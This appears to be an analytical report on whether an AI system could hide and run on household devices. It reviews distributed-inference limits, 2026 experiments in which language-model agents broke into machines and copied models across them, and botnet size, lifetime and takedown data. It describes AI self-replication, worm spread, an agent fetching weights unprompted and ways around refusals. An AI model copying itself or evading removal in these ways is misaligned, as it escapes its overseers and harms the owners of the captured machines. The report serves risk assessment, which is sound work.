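A model can also produce more than one token per pass. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them all in one pass. Classmethod (2026), a guide to running models locally, reports speed gains of 1.4 to 2.4 times with one widely used program. The same gain would cut the 2.9 days to between 1.2 and 2.1 days.

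When the 500 devices work in turn on one text, nearly all of them are idle at any moment, so they could work on other texts in the meantime. With 500 texts in progress, the network could write up to 20 tokens a second in total, but each text would still take 2.9 days. This would be useful for sending large numbers of unrelated scam messages, but not for an agent that has to see the result of one action before it chooses the next.

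Memory also limits how many texts the devices can handle at once, because a running model stores intermediate results for each text to avoid reprocessing earlier tokens. In a calculation for far smaller models, Epoch AI allows about 7 GB for a text of 8,000 tokens. At that rate, 500 such texts would need 3.5 TB, more than the model itself.

A single data-centre server avoids nearly all of these limits. One of the latest servers with eight high-end AI chips has more than 2 TB of fast memory, so it can hold the entire model and run it at full speed. The limits in this example restrict an AI system that hides on household devices, but they offer no protection if it gets into a powerful server whose owner is not paying attention.

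### How much memory devices have

The best public figures for home computers come from Valve's survey of machines that use Steam, its online game store. According to the news site HotHardware, the July 2026 survey found 16 GB of graphics memory on 25.9 per cent of systems and 8 GB on 25.3 per cent, making 16 GB the most common size for the first time.

HotHardware doubted that so many people own 16 GB graphics cards, since the most common individual models are cheaper ones with less memory. It suspected that the survey was counting ordinary memory that some computers share with their graphics chip. Judd (2026), in *Steam Hardware Survey*, also questioned the November memory count. The figures for individual cards are probably more reliable. Schroth (2026), in *November Steam Survey*, reported that the RTX 5070 narrowly overtook the five-year-old RTX 3060 as the most common card that month.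 Both normally have 12 GB. But even these figures describe people who play games on their computers, and many office PCs and cheap laptops have no separate graphics card.

Other household devices have much less memory. Phones typically have 4 to 16 GB, television boxes 1 to 4 GB, and home routers about 128 MB to 1 GB. The operating system and the owner's programs already use much of this memory. The table generously assumes that all of it is free, and that the devices work strictly one at a time with a delay of 50 milliseconds per hop.

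| Device | Memory assumed | Devices needed for 2 TB | Delay per token | Time for 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home router | 0.5 GB | 4,000 | 200 seconds | 23 days |
| Television box | 2 GB | 1,000 | 50 seconds | 5.8 days |
| Phone | 8 GB | 250 | 12.5 seconds | 1.4 days |
| Common gaming card | 12 GB | 167 | 8.4 seconds | 23 hours |
| Most expensive MacBook Pro | 128 GB | 16 | 0.8 seconds | 2.2 hours |

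The first two rows show the devices most typical of botnets. Gaming computers would make a far better network, but their owners are more likely to notice when the graphics card is busy.

### What volunteer systems have achieved

People have run large models over the internet openly, with the consent of everyone involved. Borzunov, Baranchuk and colleagues (2022) built the best-documented system, Petals, so that researchers and hobbyists could pool their graphics cards. Each volunteer's machine holds several consecutive layers. A user's computer looks for a fast chain of machines that together hold the whole model, then sends its text through the chain once for every new token.

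The main test used BLOOM, an open-weight model with 176 billion weights. At 16 bits per weight, it needed 352 GB, or 44 machines with 8 GB of graphics memory each. Storing the weights at 8 bits cut the number of machines to 22 and halved the delay.

In the most realistic test, BLOOM ran on 14 machines in private homes and university laboratories across Europe and North America. It generated 0.83 tokens a second, or 10,000 tokens in about three hours and twenty minutes. This was slow even then, but several times faster than using a single graphics card and fetching the weights from the computer's main memory for every token. Borzunov and colleagues calculated that the single-card method took at least 5.5 seconds per token on the best hardware of the time.

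*Distributed Inference and Fine-tuning of Large Language Models Over The Internet* (Borzunov, Ryabinin and colleagues, 2023) provides a check on the hop formula. The researchers split Llama 2, a model with 70 billion weights, over three servers and varied the network between them. As expected, cutting the bandwidth from 1 Gbit/s to 100 Mbit/s made no difference to the writing speed, because the result passed along for each token is small, only about 24 kilobytes for a model the size of GPT-3. But raising the round-trip delay from under 5 milliseconds to 100 reduced the speed from 2.29 to 1.57 tokens a second. The extra 0.2 seconds per token matches the expected delay from four one-way trips of 50 milliseconds: one from the user to the first server, two between servers, and one back to the user.

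In the tests, total output also rose with the number of users, though each user got text more slowly. With ten gaming cards on a fast network, BLOOM generated 1.65 tokens a second for a single user. With ten users at once, each got 1.17, so total output was about seven times as high. With a delay of 100 milliseconds and less bandwidth, each of the ten got only 0.34.

Reading is much faster than writing because the tokens of an existing text can pass through the chain together. The 14 volunteer machines read existing text at 32.6 tokens a second, about forty times as fast as they wrote. An agent that mostly reads long files and writes short commands would therefore be delayed less than the 2.9-day figure implies.

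Unreliable machines were a bigger obstacle. In a test with a small model on four graphics cards, Borzunov and colleagues made one in every hundred transfers fail. The standard method, which starts again after each failure, could not generate 1,024 tokens within an hour. Their method keeps a record of what it has sent so that a replacement machine can catch up. It still generated about two tokens a second, but it relies on several machines holding each part of the model, which multiplies the memory the network needs.

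Petals is good evidence that a model too big for any one home computer can run on a few dozen of them. It is weak evidence about cheap devices, because its volunteers needed a graphics card with at least 8 GB of memory and a 100 Mbit/s connection. It is also weak evidence about the largest models, because BLOOM at 8 bits per weight is roughly a ninth of the size of Kimi K3. A network of 65 gaming cards with 24 GB each could hold Kimi K3, but it would take about 3.3 seconds per token, or nine hours for 10,000 tokens. Cards with 24 GB are also expensive and uncommon, and this network too would need spares.

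Machines in the same room do far better. In the newsletter *Import AI 432*, Clark describes how the company Exo Labs combined two desktop computers built for AI work, one with a faster processor and the other with faster memory. The first read the input and the second wrote the output. With a model of eight billion weights, the pair read 8,192 tokens in 1.47 seconds and wrote 32 more in 0.85 seconds, 2.8 times as fast as the slower machine alone. The model would have fitted on either computer, so the experiment shows how to gain speed, not how to run a model too large for one machine. Each of these computers costs thousands of dollars, and few people own two. Discussing a different project in the same issue, Clark writes that most computers come with neither a language model nor a chip powerful enough to run one.

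### Training is harder still

A hidden system might also try to train itself to become more capable. Training suits slow networks better than generating text does in one respect, because the training text already exists and the model can process many tokens at once. But training needs far more memory and calculation. Borzunov and colleagues estimated that fully retraining BLOOM with a common method would take almost 3 TB of memory, over eight times as much as the weights alone. The machines must also keep exchanging corrections to all the weights, which is why data centres connect their servers at 400 Gbit/s or more.

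Newer methods have greatly reduced this traffic. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) describes one family, DiLoCo, in which each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites average their results. In theory this works over connections slower than 100 Mbit/s. A similar method, used to train the model Covenant-72B, compressed the exchanged data 146-fold with a negligible loss of quality. The machines spent 94.5 per cent of their time calculating rather than waiting for the network.

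Low-communication training has weakened the bandwidth limit for organisations with several modest clusters, but each site still has to hold a whole copy of the model or share one with a small group of others. Rahman's analysis also assumes that the sites have data-centre chips. A network of television boxes would still lack the memory and processing power. Smaller adjustments are easier, and Petals users could train their own compact add-on without changing the shared weights.

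### How fast the gap is closing

The example of 500 devices uses a model with a trillion weights at 16 bits each. At 4 bits, the same model takes up 500 GB and needs 125 devices. The delay falls to about 6 seconds per token, so 10,000 tokens take 17 hours. Reducing the number of active parameters helps less when the model is spread across devices, because it shortens the time spent reading memory but about as many devices still have to take part. It helps a great deal on a single machine that can hold the whole model, and Classmethod reports that almost all new models for local use have a mixture-of-experts design.

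The largest change comes from small models that can do what only large ones could do before. A 15 GB model would need four devices with 4 GB each, and the network delay would be 0.2 seconds per token, or about 33 minutes for 10,000 tokens. It would also fit on a single good gaming graphics card, with no network delay. Cheap hardware is slow even with small models. Zhou and Freeman measured 0.39 tokens per second on television boxes, which is about seven hours for the same text.

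Epoch AI has measured how far the best models that fit on one consumer graphics card trail the best models overall. Its researchers estimated the largest model that would fit on the best gaming card of the time, with weights stored at 4 bits each and room for 8,000 tokens of text. The limit was about 28 billion weights for the RTX 4090, which has 24 GB of memory, and about 40 billion for its successor, the 32 GB RTX 5090. They then compared the scores of the best models below that size with the best scores overall, and calculated the average time between the two trends.

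The lag was 6.3 months on a composite index of several tests, 7.4 months on a test of difficult science questions, and 12.4 months on LM Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small models to particular tests, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer. The data end in August 2025. A more recent Epoch AI comparison, which has no limit on model size, found that the best open-weight models have trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026.

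However, the RTX 5090 is a high-end card that sold for just under 2,500 dollars when Epoch AI made the comparison. If the same memory allowances applied to a 12 GB card, only about five billion weights would fit, and none would fit on an 8 GB card. These estimates are too low, because smaller models need less working memory, but the lag on typical home hardware must still be longer than on the best card.

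Results from 2026 suggest that small models have continued to improve quickly. The most expensive MacBook Pro had 128 GB of memory in both May 2024 and May 2026. Over those two years, according to a Hugging Face article, the best open-weight model it could run went from a score of 10 to 47 on the version of Artificial Analysis' index then in use. The model that scored 47 was an April release of DeepSeek V4 Flash, compressed to 81 GB by storing most of its weights at about 2 bits each. A Qwen model with 27 billion weights scored 46 and took up only 15 GB. These scores come from the full-precision versions, and the article estimates that rounding to 4 bits typically lowers the score by one to three points. The loss is slightly larger for the 2-bit version.

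A persisting system would have to work as an agent, and general test scores are a poor guide to whether a model can. Couch (2026), in *LLMs running on my laptop can drive coding agents now*, tested this directly with a small programming task. Three models that ran comfortably on a laptop had all scored zero four months earlier. Two newer ones, with 26 and 35 billion weights, each succeeded in 90 per cent of attempts, within the range of the leading closed models that Couch tested. One easy test is weak evidence about difficult tasks, but it shows that a model of this size can go from useless to reliable at a given job within months.

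If Epoch AI's lag still holds, and applies to hacking as well as to exam questions, a model as capable as the one behind the Hugging Face attack of July 2026 could run on a top gaming card in the first half of 2027. Both conditions are uncertain. Small models may do worse on long tasks than on short tests. Long tasks also need more memory for the preceding text, which leaves less room for the model's weights. Epoch AI estimates that 20,000 tokens would take up about half of the RTX 5090's memory.

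## What have experiments with self-copying models shown?

Three studies from 2026 tested whether language models can spread from machine to machine. Together they covered breaking in, transferring the weights, starting the model on the captured machine and moving on to the next. But the largest model copied needed only two data-centre chips to run, the targets had almost no protection, and nobody tried to remove the copies.

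Earlier experiments mostly tested these steps separately. In 2025, Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues tested five leading models on RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks. They found that the models had many of the necessary skills but posed no credible threat of self-replication.

### Three set-ups

The Palisade Research experiments that reached the news in May had the simplest design. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) put an agent on one machine, gave it the address of another, and told it to break in and install a working copy of a model and its scaffold there. They planted one security flaw in each target. In most runs, the two machines were actually isolated compartments on a single server with GPUs, the graphics processors that run most large AI models.

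*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, June 2026) describes a worm directed by a language model. The researchers released it into an imitation company network of 33 virtual machines, which are computers simulated in software. The network included servers, workstations and small internet-connected devices, and five were designated GPU hosts. Every machine had at least one planted weakness, which the worm had to find for itself. The researchers ran the experiment 15 times, for seven days each time.

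Zhou and Freeman of Anthropic published three separate tests in October. They tested whether small models could set up inference on nine types of hardware, whether a model with 26 billion weights could run across 15 television boxes, and whether a worm could spread through eight cloud machines imitating Android devices.

| | Air and colleagues | Guan and colleagues | Zhou and Freeman, spreading test |
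|---|---|---|---|
| Machines | GPU servers | 33 virtual machines, 5 of them designated GPU hosts | 8 emulated Android devices |
| How the agent got in | Planted flaw, at a known address | Planted flaws that it had to find | Open port with no login |
| Where the directing model ran | On the attacking machine, for open-weight models | On a shared pool of GPUs | On a separate server |
| Did a copied model direct the next attack? | Yes, for up to three hops | Not in the main runs | No |

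### Copying a model from server to server

Air and colleagues counted a run as successful if the new copy answered a request. Their published success rates exclude runs in which the model refused the task, which raises the rates considerably for some models.

| Model directing the attack | Successes, excluding refusals | Share of all runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 29 of 36 (81%) | 73% |
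| Qwen3.6, 27 billion weights | 16 of 48 (33%) | 27% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12 of 36 (33%) | 15% |
| Qwen3.5, 122 billion weights | 9 of 47 (19%) | 7% |
| Qwen3.6, 35 billion weights | 4 of 31 (13%) | 13% |
| Qwen3.5, 35 billion weights | 0 of 25 (0%) | 0% |

Claude Opus 4.6 had no access to its own weights, so its 81 per cent success rate is for installing the 122-billion-weight Qwen model, not for copying itself. Any further attack from the new machine would depend on Qwen, which succeeded far less often.

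The figure is better evidence of how quickly the relevant skills are improving. Claude Opus 4, released nine months before Opus 4.6, scored only 6 per cent on the same test. Casanova-Mazet, an expert quoted by Live Science, called this trajectory the part of the study that was "genuinely new".

Open-weight models have improved too. The older of the two 35-billion-weight models gained full control of the target in 36 per cent of runs, and the newer one in 81 per cent. The newer model also produced four working copies and the older one produced none, but there were so few runs that this difference could be due to chance.

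Refusals stopped many attempts. The largest Qwen model refused 77 of 124 times at the first target and 327 of 421 times at the third. But refusals are weak protection when a model's weights are public, because anyone can train the model not to refuse.

Gaining control of the target was often easier than getting a model to run on it. The 27-billion-weight model took control in 28 runs and transferred its weights in 27 of them, but produced a working copy in only 16. Claude Opus 4.5 transferred the weights in 86 per cent of its runs but produced a responding copy in 16 per cent. Air and colleagues attribute most failures in the copying stage to transfers that timed out or to text that exceeded what a model can process at once.

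There is reason for some caution about the paper's suggestion that consumer hardware could produce the same result. At 4 bits per weight, the two smaller Qwen3.6 models would fit on a top gaming card with 32 GB of memory, but the tests used a data-centre chip with 80 GB. The gaming card would leave much less room for the text of a long task, and running out of that room was already a common cause of failure in the tests.

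Each replication took 30 to 60 minutes, including the time to copy the weights, which were about 119 GB for the largest model. Most runs took place inside one server, so the weights usually did not have to cross the internet. Uploading 119 GB from a home connection at 20 Mbit/s would take 13 hours for the transfer alone. In some runs, however, the agent avoided the upload limit by downloading the weights from Hugging Face, although nobody had suggested it.

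The most realistic test used four rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, each with one data-centre GPU. The researchers started the 27-billion-weight model on the first machine and did not intervene again. It broke into the second machine and installed itself there. The new copy did the same to the third, and the next copy to the fourth. Making the three copies took 2 hours and 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes each. The researchers then stopped the experiment while the last copy was still working.

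This is the best evidence so far that a running copy can produce another running copy without human help, but a single successful chain gives no success rate. The tests inside one server do give rates for the 122-billion-weight model. Again excluding refusals, it succeeded 19 per cent of the time at the first hop, 9 per cent at the second and 6 per cent at the third. The researchers started each new hop from a saved copy that had already worked. Multiplying the three rates suggests that about one chain in a thousand would complete all three hops if every copy had a single attempt.

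Outside the laboratory, though, a copy that fails can try again elsewhere. If each attempt takes an hour and 6 per cent succeed, a copy succeeds about once every 17 hours. If it keeps its machine for ten days, it leaves about 14 successors, and the population grows as long as each copy leaves more than one on average. A low success rate therefore does little to limit growth as long as there are plenty of suitable targets.

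Air and colleagues think the main bottleneck is likely to be finding GPU servers that are both reachable and vulnerable. They gave the agent the target's address, so they did not test this step. They say that only a small share of internet-facing servers have suitable GPUs, but they expect that share to grow and models to shrink.

### Many copies of the program, few of the model

Guan and colleagues' worm gained elevated access to an average of 23.1 of the 33 hosts and left running copies on 20.4 of them. In some runs it reached a seventh generation, meaning copies seven steps removed from the original.

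But most of these copies were of the agent program alone, not the language model. A machine without a GPU received only this program, which sent its queries to a model running elsewhere in the network. By design, only the five GPU hosts could hold new copies of the model. In the main runs, even those hosts held none, because the researchers had just 30 GPUs and wanted to simulate several networks at once. Instead, a shared pool of GPUs answered all the queries.

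The researchers tested the missing step separately, on machines with GPUs physically attached. The worm installed a working model and launched a new copy of itself in 22 of 32 attempts, or 68.8 per cent. Guan and colleagues argue that the shared pool did not inflate the number of infected hosts, because a worm that fails to install a new model can use one that is already running. They accept that the pool may have made the spread look faster than it would be for an attacker starting with a single GPU.

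With this division of labour, a router needs only enough memory for the small program, which removes one of the strictest limits on household devices. Such a network could include thousands of weak devices and need only a few strong ones.

The worm's reliance on GPU hosts is also a weakness. Guan and colleagues write that the worm has no single point of failure, because its programs switch to another GPU host if one goes down. Losing any one host would not stop it, but if defenders took every machine running the model offline, the remaining programs would have nothing to direct them. In a network like the one in the experiment, defenders would have to take down at most five captured hosts and the attacker's own machine. In an office with no suitable GPU, the worm would depend entirely on computing from outside.

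The worm also spread slowly compared with ordinary malware. It took about five days to reach half the network, because every target required hundreds of queries to the model. The number of infected hosts grew roughly linearly at first, by about three a day, and then more slowly as the easier targets ran out. It would have grown exponentially if every copy had made new ones at a steady rate. The copies had a fixed pool of GPUs and only 33 possible targets, which may explain part of the difference.

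Individual break-in attempts succeeded 44 per cent of the time, and the worm made up for failures by trying again from other machines. Once it controlled a host, it installed a running copy 88 per cent of the time. This reliability depended heavily on human engineering. The model kept making errors when it handled installation on its own, so the researchers built much of the process into ready-made tools, and the model had to intervene only when those failed.

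Guan and colleagues conclude that the scaffold's design, rather than the model's ability, is the main constraint on what such systems can do. If so, file size is less of a barrier than it seems, since a good scaffold is tiny and can make up for a smaller model. A good scaffold could also make up for gaps in the model's knowledge. Three additional hosts had flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training ended. When given the published information about these flaws, the model gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts. Patching one known flaw would therefore not necessarily stop a worm of this kind, although it could stop earlier worms that relied on a fixed list of flaws.

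### On cheap devices

Both studies used data-centre or workstation GPUs. Zhou and Freeman are more directly relevant to the idea of an AI running on television boxes, but they tested the parts of that scenario separately.

In the simplest test, of installation, a model with nine billion weights got inference running on eight of the nine types of hardware. This matters because household devices vary so much that a fixed installation program may fail on one its author did not anticipate. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, when models left notes for their successors, the success rate at the set-up task rose from 45 per cent in the first generation to as much as 84 per cent in later ones. A population of models could therefore improve at the task without changing any weights.

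For the second test, the researchers bought 15 television boxes with 4 GB of memory each, at about 55 dollars apiece, and split a version of Google's Gemma 4 model across them. The boxes ran at 0.39 tokens a second, which is about seven hours for 10,000 tokens.

In the ideal case, where only network delay takes time, four such boxes write the same text in 33 minutes with a 15 GB model. The 15 real boxes took nearly 13 times as long with a model that takes up 13 GB at 4 bits per weight. Part of the gap may come from precision, because at 16 bits the same model takes up 52 GB and nearly fills all the boxes. The rest presumably comes from slow processors and the memory each box needs for its own software. Moving the boxes to 15 different homes would slow them further, to about nine hours for the same text if each hop added 50 milliseconds of delay.

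A single cheap device can hold only a much weaker model. Saxton (2026), in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, tried a model with one billion weights, stored in a 768 MB file, on a small home computer with 4 GB of memory. Saxton gave the model three rules and a list of three devices it could control, but it tried to switch on a garage light that did not exist. This is only one informal trial, but a model that makes such basic errors seems unlikely to be able to break into another computer.

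In the third test, a worm had to find the other emulated devices, copy itself to each and set up a working model there. Of the open-weight models tested, only GLM-5.2, an earlier version of Z.ai's GLM-5.3, completed all the steps. It reached all eight devices in four of five trials. Models with 30 billion weights or fewer could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them.

GLM-5.2 ran on a separate server because the emulated devices that it captured were too small for it, according to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026). The models that the worm installed on those devices did not have to continue the attack. Switching off the server would have stopped the spread, even with working models on all eight devices.

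Zhou and Freeman roughly estimate that a small model will match GLM-5.2 at this task by the end of 2026 if small models keep improving at their historical rate. Even a small model with the right skills would still be limited by the speed of its hardware. At 0.39 tokens a second, the hundreds of queries per target that Guan and colleagues report could take days.

They also expect a population of such models to spread slowly, with the number of infected devices doubling every few days. This is a projection, since none of their tests had small models spreading from the devices they ran on. Simple arithmetic gives a similar result under favourable assumptions. If a model running on 15 boxes had to write 10,000 tokens to capture each new box, it would gain one every seven hours and have a second set of 15 after about four and a half days.

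That calculation leaves out the boxes the group loses. If each box stays in the group for ten days on average, a group of 15 loses one every 16 hours, so nearly half of the newly captured boxes only replace lost ones. If each capture takes more than about 22,000 tokens, the group loses boxes faster than it gains them and eventually stops working. The group could raise this limit by working on several targets at once. Still, at these speeds, as little as doubling the text needed per target could turn a group that doubles in days into one that dies out.

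### How realistic were the tests?

The Anthropic study drew the sharpest criticism. Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the Rocky Linux operating system and head of the software company CIQ, objected that the researchers' own software launched the agents, that the agents had instructions to spread, and that the target devices required no login. According to Nolan, Kurtzer called the experiment "engineered to succeed" and said it still failed to demonstrate the claim in its headline. The Dispute Index reports similar objections from the AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and from Brandon Vigliarolo of the technology news site The Register. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, saw the study as a reminder to watch for capability thresholds.

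Zhou and Freeman had already conceded much of this in the study. They described the results with open devices as an upper bound on real-world success and wrote, as Saxton quotes, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator". They mainly claimed that small models *may* be capable of replicating without a data centre, and their forecast depends on further progress. The critics are right that the tests did not demonstrate such replication, but the lack of a demonstration in October is only weak evidence about what models will be able to do a few months later.

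The missing login that Kurtzer points out greatly affects how many devices a worm could reach, and so how fast it could grow. Kurtzer also objects to the instructions to spread. All three studies gave them, so none shows whether an AI system would spread on its own initiative. That doesn't affect whether a system could spread, and it is irrelevant if a criminal builds the worm. Air and colleagues cite the UK's AI Security Institute, which reported no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its tests, even as success on its replication tasks rose from 5 per cent in 2023 to 60 per cent in 2025.

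The separate server seems a more serious problem for the claim about cheap devices, because a worm that relies on a powerful machine elsewhere is still subject to the limits on memory and speed. The Palisade chain needed no outside server, but only because it ran on machines with data-centre GPUs.

The other two studies also used weak targets. Air and colleagues left out the firewalls and intrusion detection that a real company would normally have, and they stored login details where a successful intruder could find them, which real web applications rarely do. They respond that their main contribution is the copying that follows a break-in, and that hacking ability is advancing independently. The July attack on Hugging Face supports the second point, because agents broke into a real company. But a leading closed model was mainly responsible for that attack, and it may well be far too large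 to fit on one GPU.

Guan and colleagues tested a wider range of flaws, many of which attackers actively use, but their network was unusually open. Every machine could reach every other, and none had antivirus or active firewall software. They call this layout a worst case. Five of the 33 machines had GPUs, which is a high share for an ordinary office, though perhaps not for a company that works on AI. The researchers deliberately gave the prototype no concealment features, and it left recognisable traces. They warn that a real attacker could add such features, so the experiment can't be used to estimate how long a worm would go unnoticed.

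### Larger models and longer survival

None of the studies copied a model close in size to the largest ones. Kimi K3's published files are about 13 times as large as the 119 GB that Palisade's agents moved. On a fast link between data centres, the larger size would add only hours to the transfer. Memory is the harder limit, because the 122-billion-weight Qwen model ran on two 80 GB GPUs, while Kimi K3 would need at least 20. That rules out most of the GPU servers a smaller model could use, and Air and colleagues already regard suitable servers as scarce.

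The experiments also provide little evidence about how long copies would last. They measured how quickly copies can make new ones (*b* in the growth ratio *b*/*d*) under favourable conditions, with the rate of removal (*d*) set to zero. The longest runs lasted seven days, and no defender cleaned a machine, blocked a connection or switched off a server. Guan and colleagues write that surviving copies could break back into machines that defenders have cleaned. The worm's design may well allow this, but defenders would normally also repair the flaw it had used, and it would then have to find another way in.

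## What do large botnets show about size, lifetime and removal?

Botnets are the best evidence of how many machines a hidden system could hold, and for how long, because they have faced attempts to remove them, unlike the copies in the replication experiments. They have held other people's devices for months or years while police, security companies and internet providers worked against them. The largest botnets of 2025 and 2026 had around two million devices each. Published figures are often several times higher because most count internet addresses rather than machines.

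### Counting infected machines

Defenders sometimes take over a server that infected machines report to, and log the address of every connection. A count of these addresses can be too high because one machine's address can change, as on Overnet, or too low because several machines in one home or office can share an address.

The clearest measurement of these errors comes from Torpig, a botnet that stole bank details and passwords from Windows computers. Stone-Gross, Cova and colleagues controlled it for ten days and reported the results in *Your Botnet is My Botnet* (2009). Each infected machine sent an identifier based mainly on its hard disk, so they could count machines directly. They found about 182,800 machines but 1,247,642 IP addresses, nearly seven times as many, and one machine used 694 of them.

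The size of the error depended on the practices of local internet providers. Germany had about 13 addresses per infected machine and the United States fewer than three. Counting addresses would have suggested that Germany had twice as many infections as the United States, when it had less than half as many. On some private networks, counting addresses would have undercounted machines, because 9,336 machines shared 2,753 addresses.

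An exact count of a botnet's machines can measure either its footprint, the total number infected over a period, or its live population, the number connected at the same time. Torpig's live population averaged 48,532, or 27 per cent of its ten-day footprint. A hidden system could store files across the whole footprint if it could wait for machines to come online, but to run a model across several devices it would need them online together.

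Counting IP addresses gives a more accurate estimate of a botnet's size over shorter periods. Over one hour, the number of addresses was within about 1 per cent of the number of Torpig machines online, because few machines changed address that quickly. Over a day, the two numbers differed by 36.5 per cent.

News reports still confuse addresses with machines. *Dogged Russia-based botnet dismantled after 23-year run* (Kapko, 2026) reported that Sality, a botnet first seen in 2003, had infected more than 11 million devices before the authorities disrupted it. That figure was Europol's count of addresses over the botnet's lifetime, according to The Sofia Globe's *Bulgaria takes part in global operation to disrupt Sality botnet* (2026). Europol put the peak at up to one million machines. A little over 15,000 machines were infected at the time of the operation, according to *Peer Pressure* (2026)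 by the security company CrowdStrike, which helped carry it out.

Estimates for Kimwolf, a recent botnet made up mostly of Android television boxes, are more consistent. *Kimwolf Exposed*, a report by the Chinese security firm XLab, gives 2.7 million addresses over three days in December 2025 and 1.83 million on the busiest day. XLab concluded that Kimwolf had more than 1.8 million devices. The number of addresses seen in a day can overstate the number of devices, but XLab could see only some of the control servers, which would make its count too low. Another firm, Synthient, estimated just over two million devices. SecurityWeek reports about 12 million addresses a week, or about six per device, which is close to Torpig's ratio.

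| Botnet | Main devices | Size | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torpig | Windows computers | 182,800 over ten days in 2009 | Operators regained control |
| Conficker | Windows computers | Nearly 1 million six years after losing its operators | Abandoned but still installed |
| Mirai | Routers, cameras | 600,000 at its peak in 2016 | Shrank; others reused its code |
| Sality | Personal computers | Up to 1 million at its peak; 15,000 in August 2026 | Cut off from its operator |
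| Kimwolf | Android television boxes | About 2 million in early 2026 | Control servers seized in March 2026 |
| Popa | Smart TVs, streaming boxes | At least 2 million in mid-2026 | Domains seized in July 2026 |

### How fast botnets grow and shrink

Mirai was the first botnet to show how many cheap household devices one network could gather. It included home routers, air-quality monitors and security cameras, according to Cloudflare's *Inside the infamous Mirai IoT Botnet*. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues, 2017) followed it for seven months. According to eSecurity Planet's report on the study, *New Research Sheds Light on the Mirai Botnet*, Mirai reached nearly 65,000 devices in its first 20 hours and then levelled off at 200,000 to 300,000. It peaked at 600,000 at the end of November 2016 and fell to about 100,000 by the end of February 2017.

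During that decline, the number of infected devices halved about every five weeks. Individual devices may have left faster, since new ones could still join. Some probably passed to rival botnets, as Mirai's code had leaked. *‘Satori’ IoT Botnet Operator Pleads Guilty* (Krebs, 2019) describes a successor based on that code that used about 100,000 devices. Its operators kept developing it under new names and infected up to 700,000 devices.

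Kimwolf grew even faster. It emerged in October 2025 from Aisuru, a botnet of internet-connected devices that had appeared about a year earlier. Krebs on Security (2026), a news site run by the journalist Brian Krebs, reports that after one takedown of its control servers, Kimwolf regrew from almost nothing to two million devices in a couple of days. Two-thirds of the infected devices were Android television boxes with no built-in security.

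The network of 100,000 devices in the earlier hidden storage example needed 10,000 new ones every day. Mirai and Kimwolf both grew much faster than that for short periods, and Torpig gained about 4,900 devices a day. These growth rates make a supply of new devices on this scale realistic, at least for a program as small as the ones these botnets used.

But a botnet can run out of new devices to infect. Kimwolf depended heavily on one weakness at a single company, which appears to have fixed it. Synthient's public warning in January slowed the botnet's spread somewhat, according to a March report by Krebs on Security (2026). Several imitators then competed for the same vulnerable devices. A fast-growing botnet may be using up easy targets that it cannot replace.

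Competition also makes it unsafe to add botnets' sizes together, because a device running several botnets is counted in each one's total even though its memory is available only once. XLab found Aisuru and Kimwolf on the same batch of devices. In late January, Krebs on Security (2026) discussed signs that Kimwolf's operators might also have access to BADBOX 2.0, another botnet of Android devices.

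### How long a device stays infected

Stone-Gross and colleagues estimated that about 49,300 machines joined Torpig during the ten days, so about 133,500 of the machines they counted must have been infected already. The average stay was roughly 27 days if machines left as fast as they joined, and longer if the botnet was growing.

Machines infected by Conficker, a Windows botnet, stayed infected far longer. Defenders took control of the addresses the botnet reported to, and its makers abandoned it. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) found that nearly a million machines were still infected six years later. In the median country, the number of infected machines fell by 37 per cent a year. If that rate stayed constant, the average machine would stay infected for a little over two years.

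That is much longer than the ten days in the earlier examples. A network of 100,000 devices that lost devices at Conficker's rate would need only about 130 new ones a day to stay the same size. If each running copy kept its machine for two years, it would have to start only one successor in that time to keep the population steady.

Removing Conficker seems to have been a low priority. Asghari and colleagues found no evidence that national anti-botnet programmes had made a difference, and clean-up seemed even slower than the replacement of machines running Windows XP. Some internet providers may have decided that a botnet without an operator was not worth the effort of removing. According to The Register (2015), about 284,000 of the remaining machines also carried software from another botnet, GameOver Zeus, so the lack of a Conficker operator did not protect them from other botnets.

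The long infections are good evidence that neglected machines remain available to intruders for years, but weaker evidence that machines able to run a large model would. A computer that nobody has updated for six years is probably old, with little memory and a slow processor. Owners of expensive graphics cards are more likely to update their software and to notice when something else is using the card. Conficker was also idle in those years, so owners had less reason to look for it than they would for a model using their processors around the clock.

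### What a takedown removes

Police and security companies usually attack a botnet's means of control, because cleaning millions of privately owned devices would take far longer. In March 2026 they acted against Aisuru, Kimwolf and two smaller botnets, JackSkid and Mossad. According to the U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026), the four together had infected more than three million devices. American investigators seized domains and virtual servers, while police in Canada and Germany targeted people suspected of running the botnets.

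Seizures like these can stop an operator from giving orders, but they don't remove the software or repair the devices. Kimwolf had already survived at least three takedowns of its control domains before mid-December 2025, according to XLab. Each time, its operators changed their software and carried on. Torpig's operators took back control from the researchers after ten days by sending out an update.

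A botnet is harder to disrupt when it has no central server. Sality's machines passed instructions directly to one another, which helped it last for 23 years. The owners of the infected computers were typically unaware that their machines belonged to it, according to the U.S. Justice Department's *Sality Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown*. Sality also lasted without earning much. CrowdStrike estimates that its main program of the past eight years stole at least $150,000 in cryptocurrency.

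CrowdStrike nevertheless isolated Sality's machines from their operator in a single coordinated operation. The operator had no practical way to update the part of the software that connected the machines, so its weaknesses were permanent. Defenders had used a similar approach against GameOver Zeus in 2014 and the Kelihos botnet in 2017. Sality's software remains on the computers until somebody removes it, and its operator is still at large, according to The Record.

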